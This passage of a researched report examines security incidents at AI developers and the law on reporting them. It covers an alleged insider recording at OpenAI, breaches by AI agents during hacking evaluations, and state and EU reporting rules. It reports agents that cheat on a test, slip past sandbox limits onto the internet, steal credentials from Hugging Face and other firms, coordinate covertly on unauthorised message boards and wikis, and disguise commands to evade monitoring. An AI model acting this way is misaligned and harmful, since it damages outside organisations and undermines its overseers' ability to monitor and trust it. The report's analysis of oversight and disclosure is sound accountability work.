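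Someone could combine a calendar entry and a room number, each harmless by itself, to learn which room to bug and when to listen. Ordinary permissions do not address this because they control access to each record separately, regardless of what the records reveal in combination. OpenAI could exclude executives' travel and meetings from the tool's searches for most staff, or limit each person's searches to projects they work on. Either change would make the tool less useful to honest employees, who often need information from other teams.

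On the other hand, such a tool can produce better evidence than an ordinary access log, because a typed question shows what the person wanted to know. A log might show only that someone opened forty calendar entries. The questions are now an important part of the prosecution's case. He used the tool for about a month, until September 16, two weeks before staff found the recorder, but no source reports that his questions triggered an alert at the time.

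Such an alert would have been hard to set sensibly. Alfozan had an innocent reason to ask about the ministry's visit, because the Saudi communications minister attended a round table he hosted in San Francisco that September. A reviewer would have had more reason to worry about the questions on leaders' locations and room calendars, which had no obvious connection with Alfozan's job.

### Suspicion by nationality

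Former employees told Reuters they were not surprised that the recorder was found, given how widely information circulated inside OpenAI. The company says it has since restricted access to sensitive work. Routine room checks and cameras also helped in this case. These measures apply to everyone, regardless of citizenship.

Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, complained to The National that his client's origin had attracted the most attention. "Where someone was born is not evidence of anything," he wrote. This is too strong as a claim about probability, because governments do look for recruits among people with ties to their country. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* records that prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees in 2019 with passing users' data to Saudi officials. A jury convicted one of them in 2022. Pernik's statement is still a sound rule for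 employers, since nearly everyone who shares a spy's nationality is innocent.

The law already forbids OpenAI from turning such a suspicion into a hiring rule. In August 2026, the company agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had shown the opposite preference by favoring temporary visa holders over US workers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to pay $3.2M to settle DOJ worker discrimination case* (2026). That case did not involve espionage, but it gives the company another reason to keep nationality out of its hiring decisions.

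A nationality screen would also work badly. Alfozan had studied at MIT and Berkeley, lived in the United States for about 15 years and held a green card. If he had become a citizen, a check for foreign passports would no longer have flagged him. A company with such a policy loses talented applicants, and its foreign staff may be less willing to report approaches from officials of their home countries, which the security team needs to know about.

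It would be fairer, and probably more effective, to require every employee to declare outside businesses, job offers from competitors and dealings with foreign officials. Ding secretly worked with Chinese AI companies while Google employed him. Alfozan, if prosecutors are right, spent months discussing a move to a Saudi venture. A dishonest employee would not declare these things, but a company that found out could act against them for breaking the rule without first proving theft.

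### Calling the FBI

In 2023 OpenAI's executives did not contact the FBI about the forum intrusion because they believed the hacker was a private individual. In 2026 the company called the FBI within days, while the motive was still unknown. This decision was easier because OpenAI had a physical device and the suspect was an employee, and because secretly recording other people's conversations is clearly a crime.

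The results still count against OpenAI's decision not to involve the FBI in 2023. OpenAI could examine the recorder and its own logs, but it could not search an employee's home or seize his personal laptop. Investigators did both, and say they found recordings that extended the suspected bugging from two days to three weeks. An FBI inquiry in 2023 might have found nothing, but OpenAI had no comparable way to learn what the intruder had kept.

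Ding's conviction is also a reason to distrust the distinction OpenAI drew in 2023. He was trying to start his own company, but the jury found that he stole Google's secrets to benefit the Chinese state.

OpenAI did lose control over the story by calling the FBI. Senior officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security six weeks before a judge said there was no spy story, and this hurt Alfozan's reputation more than OpenAI's. The filings also revealed that the recordings included outsiders' conversations and that Alfozan had allegedly photographed a confidential agreement between OpenAI and another company. No source reports whether OpenAI told that company, or the foreign government whose representatives he allegedly recorded, before prosecutors described the material in court.

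## Break-ins by the developers' own AI agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had to report break-ins carried out by their own AI agents. An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and using other programs. The companies were testing how well their agents could hack when some of the agents reached the internet and entered other organizations' systems. Unusually for companies reporting a breach, the developers held the fullest records of what had happened, and some victims did not know they had been breached.

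### Who learned what, and when

The numbers in parentheses are days since the agents first got in, given as a range where only the month is known. Cells are blank where the date is uncertain.

| Incident | First access | Developer found out | Victim told | Public told | Who broke the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 (9) | July 20 (9) | July 16 (5) by Hugging Face; July 21 (10) by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
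| Anthropic's models at three organizations | April, for the earliest | July 24 (85–114) | July 27 (88–117), with one not yet reached | July 30 (91–120) | Anthropic |
| Meta's model at one company | | | | August 5 | Meta or The Information |
| Google's incident | May | | | September (93–152) | A press report |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August (44–74) | September 10 (84) | | |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | May 24 | Weeks before September 4 | Host not contacted by September 9 (108) | September 4 (103) | Reuters |

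Anthropic is the only developer here that clearly announced its agents' break-ins before anyone else did. Google confirmed its May incident only after a press report in September.

OpenAI and Anthropic acted quickly once they knew about the break-ins. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. Anthropic took three days to contact its victims and six to publish. Most of the delay came before either company noticed the break-ins.

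In the Medicare case, an AI agent accessed the Australian government's health-insurance portal on June 18. The access was discovered in August, and the government learned of it on September 10, between 10 and 40 days later. Working out what an agent accessed can take weeks, but a developer can send a first warning before that work is finished. On October 6, the response was criticized as inadequate.

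### Hugging Face announced the attack first

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a hacking test called ExploitGym. They took credentials and some private data.

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. It described what the intruder had reached, said it was still checking whether customer data was affected, and advised users to replace their access tokens. It had also reported the attack to the police. After OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. A company can evidently publish a useful notice within days of an attack, despite large gaps in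 its knowledge, if it states what they are.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's security staff to strange activity inside the company's network. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation.

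In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the July 19 alert, but that alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI was able to match the two incidents within a day partly because Hugging Face had kept good records.

### The warnings OpenAI had

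A company that tests a model's hacking skills with some safeguards switched off has knowingly put an attacker inside its own network, so it should find it easy to assume breach. Yet Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before July 11.

In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were misusing an internal service to exchange messages and reach other machines, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the service had crashed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and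 agents were back on the internet within about a day.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July 5 incident were unaware of the message board's existence or importance. Others at the company had already seen it twice. OpenAI therefore failed to notify its own leaders before the question of telling outsiders arose.

The June 27 alert is the most damaging of these facts, and it is easy to miss. The blog post's timeline of 16 events omits it, as does the technical report's list of key events, which skips from June 26 to June 29. Only the report's main text describes the decision to let the test run. OpenAI still deserves credit for disclosing the alert, since nobody outside the company could have discovered it.

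According to the technical report, agents in unrelated training runs had also used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally left public, on May 13 and 26. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack. The unauthorized access to those users' accounts began as much as 69 days before OpenAI announced anything.

OpenAI has since changed the rule that failed on June 27. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, which puts the assume-breach principle into practice. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but monitoring that was improved after an incident is expected to do well on that same incident. Checking whether it catches behavior nobody has seen before would be a better test,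 but outsiders cannot run it.

### Anthropic found its cases when it looked

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted Anthropic to examine its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all such tests that day, and had identified three incidents by July 24. In the most serious, a Claude model took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model broke into a company's web application.

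Anthropic had held records of the earliest incidents since April but had not searched them for this problem. Finding all three incidents took about a day. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring or a more thorough review of transcripts could have revealed the fault sooner. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins and probably would not have learned of them otherwise.

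Six runs, or about one in 23,500, caused the three incidents. At that rate, a developer that runs tests by the hundred thousand should expect a few cases, and a spot check of a thousand transcripts would most likely have missed all six. The count covers only hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, so it can't be used to estimate the rate for other kinds of work or for developers that have not searched. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson of Bloomberg that Anthropic found the hacks "because they started looking for them" and that nobody knows how widespread such hacking is. A developer's lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, unless it has described its search.

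Anthropic called the review "proactive", which is fair in the sense that no victim had complained. It also argued that its case was milder than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's agents had broken out through an unknown flaw, whereas Claude had used a connection that Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, had left open by mistake after telling the model it had no internet access. This is a reason to judge the model less harshly but the company more harshly, since leaving a connection open and unchecked for months is a more basic mistake than missing an undiscovered flaw in another firm's software. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Bloomberg that many security specialists would see it as "sloppy". Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, called the conduct of both companies negligence.

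The search then helped expose a third case. On August 5 Meta said that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another organization's service after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access. Pardesi and Dey reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* that Irregular told Reuters this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed. Meta said it was investigating. The Information also published details from unnamed sources, including a claim that the model had altered the victim's internal systems. It is unclear whether Meta made its statement before or after that report.

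This sequence of events strongly supports public disclosure. OpenAI could have satisfied Hugging Face, the company it had harmed most, by telling it privately. Anthropic would then have had no particular reason to open its transcripts two days later, and at least two more organizations would not have learned that someone had been in their systems. The people who benefit most from an announcement may have no connection to the company or its customers. This weakens the reasoning of OpenAI's executives in 2023 that they did not need to announce a breach in which customers lost nothing.

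### The German wiki and the missing standard

On September 4, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers, to swap advice on cheating in tests for part of the spring. The article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* by Seetharaman and Satter, drew on research led by the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, which had counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks and kept it quiet while executives dealt with Hugging Face.

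Anyone can edit the wiki, so it is debatable whether this was a break-in. One outside specialist thought the attempts to tamper with the site itself amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disagreed. The harm was modest, though the site's operator spent hours cleaning up.

It is also unclear when OpenAI found out. According to the timeline Willison compiled from the research, the agents posted on the wiki from May 24 to June 22 and again briefly in early July. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities linked to OpenAI. If so, somebody there may have known in June, more than ten weeks before the public did. Reuters placed the employees' visits after the episode, which would fit a later discovery. The agents may instead have stopped because their test ended.

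After Reuters reported the incident, OpenAI confirmed it in a statement on X, without saying when it had learned of it. OpenAI argued that the wiki was a case of misalignment, meaning that a model had not followed its developers' intentions, and that it resembled cases the company had already disclosed. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

The first argument has some merit. On July 28 OpenAI had mentioned that its models used various public web services, and in August it described agents leaving each other messages on outside sites. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had also published a remark by OpenAI researchers that the models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. A careful reader could have known about the behavior, but a website's owner could not have known that it had happened on their site.

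The second argument is accurate but doesn't fully justify OpenAI's conduct. Models take small unintended shortcuts constantly during training, and announcing each one would make the serious cases hard to notice. Companies need a threshold for disclosure, and none has been agreed yet. That explains why OpenAI might hesitate to announce the incident publicly, but not why nobody there wrote to the site. Telling people that your software has been misusing their property is an ordinary courtesy. OpenAI had done so in July, without any industry standard, when it notified the owners of other services its agents had used. Anthropic did the same within three days.

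OpenAI had drafted part of a standard for its own staff. The August technical report lists behavior that should trigger escalation inside the company, including unauthorized coordination between agents and getting around third parties' security controls. The wiki clearly counts as unauthorized coordination. A public standard could require developers to tell the owner whenever an agent changes or enters an outside system without permission, and to tell the public when the owner cannot be found or when others may have the same problem.

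Five days after the first story, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that several groups of investigators had found the same agents on other sites. One researcher listed 18 sites, and Von Arx, Nightingale's chief executive, listed 23. Reuters could not verify every claim. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, said OpenAI had not contacted him. OpenAI did not directly answer when Reuters asked whether it was contacting site owners. It said it would soon share a framework for reporting misalignment.

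Nolan wrote that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. The claim is narrower in the copy of the Reuters story on the Euronext website, where four people said that attempts to widen the investigation met resistance from others at OpenAI, including legal advisers. OpenAI told Reuters it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation, and by Nolan's account it later denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. As reported, neither denial covers pressure from executives. The evidence on both sides consists of assertions, and the sources are anonymous, so it is reasonable to conclude only that some employees wanted a wider inquiry than they got.

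### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

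METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, and found that about 700 had joined the attack. It also corrected OpenAI's July account, which had described models searching Hugging Face's database for test solutions. METR concluded that the agents mostly had the answers already and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test would be scored.

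METR found that the agents had tried to falsify the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had successfully disguised some commands as different ones. All the examples METR found were small and obvious trials. But agents also gained administrator access to the system that held the message board before OpenAI copied its contents on July 20, and METR could not rule out that some had altered or deleted messages.

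METR could add very little about OpenAI's conduct, because OpenAI set the dates and most of the relevant questions were out of scope. METR did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs. It did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR stated that it had disclosed every important redaction.

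According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough inquiry would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved. In this case, METR had most of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers, but could not run the main model. To get through the material, it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR admitted that it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately deceived it during the analysis.

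The investigators also acknowledged that they depend on good relations with AI companies. They wrote that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting, but they stood by their conclusions. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such an inquiry needs dozens of people with no relationship to protect. He is right about the incentive, but three people working on OpenAI's terms still reported facts that OpenAI had not published.

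Outsiders also checked OpenAI's disclosures without being invited. Hugging Face's own logs of more than 17,000 events independently supported the attack dates. Nightingale had only public traces and so saw less than an invited team would, but unlike such a team it could choose what to investigate, and it found an incident that OpenAI had not announced. Anthropic's account has had less checking of either kind. Anthropic has not named the victims, so journalists can't ask them about it, and about a month after its disclosure it was still planning an independent review with METR.

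### The official inquiries

While OpenAI was still investigating, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, and Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, both Democrats, asked whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said OpenAI refused to answer. OpenAI did send the European Commission a report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived.

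In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. On September 30 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers.

These inquiries could still answer questions that METR had to leave unanswered. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, and internal messages should show who decided on June 27 to let the test continue, when an OpenAI employee first recognized the agents on the German wiki, and whether anyone told colleagues not to talk about it.

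## Which of these incidents the law required anyone to report

When Reuters revealed what OpenAI's agents had done on the German wiki, OpenAI replied that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. Several laws require companies to report security incidents, but most apply only when someone obtains personal data or suffers physical harm. Intruders at AI developers have mostly taken knowledge instead. As far as the public facts show, OpenAI broke no reporting law by not disclosing the 2023 forum intrusion, and it could probably withhold a similar one legally today.

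### The rules

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California breach-notification law | Someone acquires listed kinds of personal information | 30 days from discovery | Affected residents; the attorney general if there are more than 500 | Yes, for notices sent to the attorney general |
| GDPR, the EU's privacy law | A breach of personal data, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible | Data protection authority; affected people if the risk is high | Not directly |
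| SEC Form 8-K, for listed US companies | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material | Four business days from that judgment | The SEC, the US securities regulator | Yes, at once |
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Only through anonymized yearly summaries |
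| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Not directly |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A "serious incident" | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office | Not directly |

California's breach-notification law covers unencrypted information that "was, or is reasonably believed to have been, acquired by an unauthorized person". The information must be of a kind the law lists, such as a name together with a Social Security number or medical details, or a username with its password. A name with a salary does not qualify. Since January 2026, companies have had 30 days to give notice; before that, they had to give it without unreasonable delay.

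The GDPR is much broader. It protects "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" and counts unauthorized access as a breach, so a stranger who reads a file of personal data without copying it can trigger the duty to report.

The SEC's rule, in force since December 2023, covers unauthorized events that jeopardize a company's systems or "any information residing therein", so it is not limited to personal data. A company must report an incident if it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

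SB 53 is a California law written for the largest AI developers and in force since January 2026. The text of *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm from a "catastrophic risk". This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses, from one incident in which a model gives expert help with a mass-casualty weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
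3. Loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Under the injury condition, if a thief copied all the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report it to California until somebody got hurt. Any injury might come months later, in another country, with little to connect it to the theft. By then a report would have lost most of its value as a warning.

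Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with California's 15-day one, but the two periods start at different points. The governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), starts the 72 hours when the developer has "made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred. A developer that spends a month deciding whether its model was deceptive could therefore meet New York's deadline and miss California's.

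An earlier version of the New York law had a broader reporting requirement. According to an article on Mondaq, developers would have had to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorized access to its weights or autonomous behavior that no user requested, once they had reasonable grounds to believe such an event had occurred. Negotiations between the governor and legislators brought the final law closer to California's.

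Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets reporting deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a "serious cybersecurity breach", ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. The Code's examples of a serious breach include "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", with no mention of injury. This makes it the strongest of these rules on weights, although stolen weights alone don't clearly match any harm on the Act's list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter.

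### The forum intrusion, then and now

In April 2023 neither SB 53 nor the SEC's rule existed, and OpenAI had no listed shares, so only the laws on personal data could have required a report. If OpenAI was right that the intruder took nothing about customers or partners, the only personal data involved belonged to its staff. Their names and messages would count as personal data under the GDPR, but that law applies to companies without a European office mainly when they sell to people in Europe or monitor them, and running an internal forum in San Francisco involves neither. California requires notice only when certain listed types of data are taken, and chat messages aren't on the list.

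If the intruder copied a username and working password that a Californian employee had pasted into the forum, OpenAI may have had to notify that employee. Even then, it would not have had to tell the public, and US law does not generally require victims of trade-secret theft to report it to the FBI. The executives' decision to tell neither was therefore probably lawful.

If the same theft happened today, SB 53 would not require anyone to report it, because the stolen material was forum posts rather than model weights and nobody was injured. New York's law would not require a report either when it takes effect in January. A regulator might argue that the theft was a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the EU's Code, but the AI Act's reporting duty covers harm that an AI system leads to, and no model played a part in the theft.

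The SEC's rule is the only one that could plausibly cover the theft of the forum posts, and only if OpenAI's shares were listed. The posts are information residing on the company's systems, so the duty to report would depend on whether the theft was material. OpenAI would have had trouble calling it immaterial if the posts explained how it had trained GPT-4, its most important product, but could easily have done so if they only mentioned a launch date.

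### Grok's prompt and DeepSeek's logs

xAI had no apparent duty to report the unauthorized edit to Grok in May 2025. Nobody took personal data, xAI was a private company, and SB 53 was still a bill. If it happened today, SB 53 would still not apply. The law covers unauthorized modification of weights, but whoever edited Grok changed its system prompt, and nobody is known to have been injured.

It is less certain whether EU law would require a report. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, after the Grok edit. If Grok gave the same answers now, xAI would have to consider whether they infringed EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. Unprompted remarks about South Africa in a conversation about baseball probably would not infringe them. The reply casting doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust is harder to judge, because EU law requires member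 states to punish some forms of Holocaust denial.

xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which has sold shares to the public, so the SEC's rule is relevant too. An employee's forbidden edit jeopardizes the integrity of a company's systems, which is enough to make it a cybersecurity incident. It is doubtful that a few hours of strange posts would be material to a company that also launches rockets.

DeepSeek's open database is the clearest case for a legal duty to report. The logs contained users' chats, which often reveal who wrote them, and outsiders at Wiz had read some of them. The GDPR required DeepSeek to notify regulators within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it was unlikely to put users at risk. That exception would be hard to argue for, because the chats were stored in plain text in a database without a password. Under the Italian regulator's reasoning in the ChatGPT case,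 a company with no European office cannot deal with just one regulator, so DeepSeek may have had to notify the regulator in every EU country where users were affected.

DeepSeek told the same regulator in January 2025 that European law did not apply to it. The regulator disagreed and restricted the service in Italy. There is no public record of a notice about the database.

California's law fits this case less well because it applies only if someone acquired the data. A company that kept no connection logs may have no evidence that anyone did, and is then less likely to have to report. The data would also have to include a listed item, such as a name with medical details. A million log entries probably contain one, but this is hard to establish without reading them.

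### What Anthropic owed after the Cathedral intrusion

Cathedral's agents reached business contacts, basic user account records, salary details and job offers, which are all personal data under the GDPR if they concern identifiable people. A company doesn't have to notify a European regulator of a breach that is unlikely to put those people at risk. Anthropic could have concluded that this exception applied because Cathedral reported what it had done and said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Anthropic's complaint that Cathedral failed to disclose everything makes that conclusion harder to defend, since a company can't easily judge the risk from files it doesn't know someone opened. Even if the exception applied, the GDPR required Anthropic to keep an internal record of the breach.

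Whether California law required notice depends on details that Anthropic has not published. Names and salaries do not trigger the duty, but personnel files often contain Social Security numbers, and one such file would be enough to require notifying the employee.

The Slack messages about advanced models were probably the most valuable to a rival, but they triggered no reporting requirement. SB 53 did not apply because, by Anthropic's account, the agents never reached the model weights. Anthropic did not yet have a duty to report to the SEC because it had only applied to sell shares.

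### The attack on Hugging Face

Breach-notification laws generally bind the company that held the data. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had a duty to notify users whose personal data the agents had taken, but OpenAI had no matching duty. This arrangement works badly when the victim doesn't notice the breach, as happened with two of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into.

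Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that SB 53, the obvious law to fill that gap, arguably did not apply. Nobody was injured and losses were far below $1 billion, which left only the law's fourth category, deception. They thought the incident would meet one part of that definition because the evaluation was not designed to produce an attack on a real company. But public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the hardest part to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk".

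Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR's finding that agents had disguised some of their commands came out sixteen days later. Neither Snow nor Arnold and Llerena had this finding, which is fairly direct evidence that the agents deceived the developer's monitoring. The question of catastrophic risk would remain, but the state's conclusion looks less secure than it did at the hearing.

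The case shows a circularity that Arnold and Llerena criticize. A developer has to know whether its model was deceptive and how much the risk has grown before it knows whether it must report, even though a report is supposed to help answer those questions.

In Europe, cyberattacks count as serious breaches under the Code, and a developer has five days to report one after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on July 20, so its report would have been due by July 25. However, one of the models in the attack had not been released, and it is debatable whether the duty to report covers unreleased models.

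SB 53 lacked a reporting trigger that clearly applied to this incident. A shorter deadline would have made little difference, because OpenAI told the public a day after making the connection, and no deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened the nine days before that.

### Why research secrets fall outside

The rules on personal data protect the people the data describe, and the state AI laws guard against physical harm and very large losses. A stolen training method contains no personal data and does not directly injure anyone. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it has no similar requirement for the research that produced them.

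Stolen research could count under SB 53 only in a narrow case. The act defines property to include "intangible property", so stealing trade secrets worth more than $1 billion might qualify as a catastrophic loss. But a frontier model must have committed the theft, or a comparable act, with no meaningful human oversight, so theft by a human spy would not count.

That leaves the SEC's rule, which relies on the company's own judgment of what matters to investors. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was already publicly traded when Linwei Ding downloaded Google's AI secrets in December 2023. No source reports that Alphabet filed a cybersecurity notice about the theft. Even a serious loss of research can look small beside the revenue of a company as large as Alphabet.

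### Should the duty be wider?

The lawyers Arnold and Llerena argue that the theft of a model should be reportable even if it harms no one. They would also require reports of any event that is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, or shows that a safety measure failed. They think existing reports contain too little information. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the model was being used internally. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists the same four items for New York. An official could not learn from these items how long detection took or whether the company had missed earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena therefore want regulators to have the power to investigate.

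*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, argues that the law relies on developers to manage risks and on disclosure to produce evidence for later laws. This approach, it argues, fails if the government never learns of serious incidents. The report concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information.

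OpenAI has taken the same side since the attack. It had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it said the framework should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI may have concluded that the law was inadequate. It also had a competitive reason to support the change, because it had already faced the embarrassment of disclosure and a wider law would expose its rivals to the same.

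A Cal OES spokesperson expressed the main worry about broader reporting requirements, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Large companies deal with leaked keys and fraudulent e-mails all the time, and an agency that received a report on each could easily overlook a serious one.

The risk of too many reports depends on what triggers the duty to report. If developers had to report only cases in which a model entered someone else's systems, the number of reports would be manageable, since Anthropic found just three such cases in its entire review of its hacking tests.

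SEC commissioner Hester Peirce voted against the SEC's rule in 2023. Her dissent, "Harming Investors and Helping Hackers", argued that the required disclosures could help criminals choose their targets. This is a good objection to immediate publication, but a weaker one to the confidential reports that SB 53 and the European rules require.

But confidential reports can leak, and a government file describing unrepaired weaknesses at every leading AI developer would be an attractive target. Hackers broke into the SEC's filing system in 2016. To limit this risk, SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before sharing them. Arnold and Llerena accept that companies need clear assurances of confidentiality, but complain that some states restrict the sharing of developers' internal risk assessments so tightly that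 federal security officials may never see them.

They also suggest that, to avoid disrupting its response to an attack, a developer first send a notice saying only that something has happened, then a full report after containing the problem. For less urgent events, regular summaries could replace separate reports. They warn that a badly designed duty can discourage companies from looking for problems. If only companies that carry out a risk assessment have to report what it finds, a company can most easily avoid reporting by doing a poor assessment.

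Some of the opposition concerns who should collect the reports. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, because he thinks regulation belongs at the federal level. One practical argument for this is that a state emergency office is not equipped to investigate foreign espionage. But Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) noted that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. That is correct, except that listed companies may have to notify the SEC.

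In September Newsom ordered recommendations on widening the definition to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as quoted in CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His expert panel reported on November 18. It recommended expanding incident reports and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, and a new governor was due to take office in January.

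The proposals, as described, respond mainly to the summer's agent attacks and would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. A person who quietly copied a year of research discussions would not have caused a loss of control, so the developer might still not have to report it to anyone. A narrow addition could fix this by requiring developers to confidentially notify a government security agency when someone takes weights or unpublished research on how to train a leading model. It would cover the forum intrusion, and also the Cathedral intrusion if the Slack messages contained such research. Because the notice would be confidential, it would not expose either company to publicity while it was still making repairs.

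### What the duties have produced so far

By December 2026, no critical safety incident report filed under SB 53 was publicly known. This is weak evidence that none existed, because companies submit reports through a confidential channel, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying". The first yearly summary is due from January 2027. Because the law covers only a handful of developers, anonymized totals will either reveal very little or make it easy to guess which company they describe.

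Slightly more is on record about reporting in Europe. OpenAI notified the Irish data protection authority of the ChatGPT bug in March 2023, and in 2026 it sent the European Commission a report about the German wiki. It is unclear whether OpenAI sent that report because the AI Act required it or by choice.

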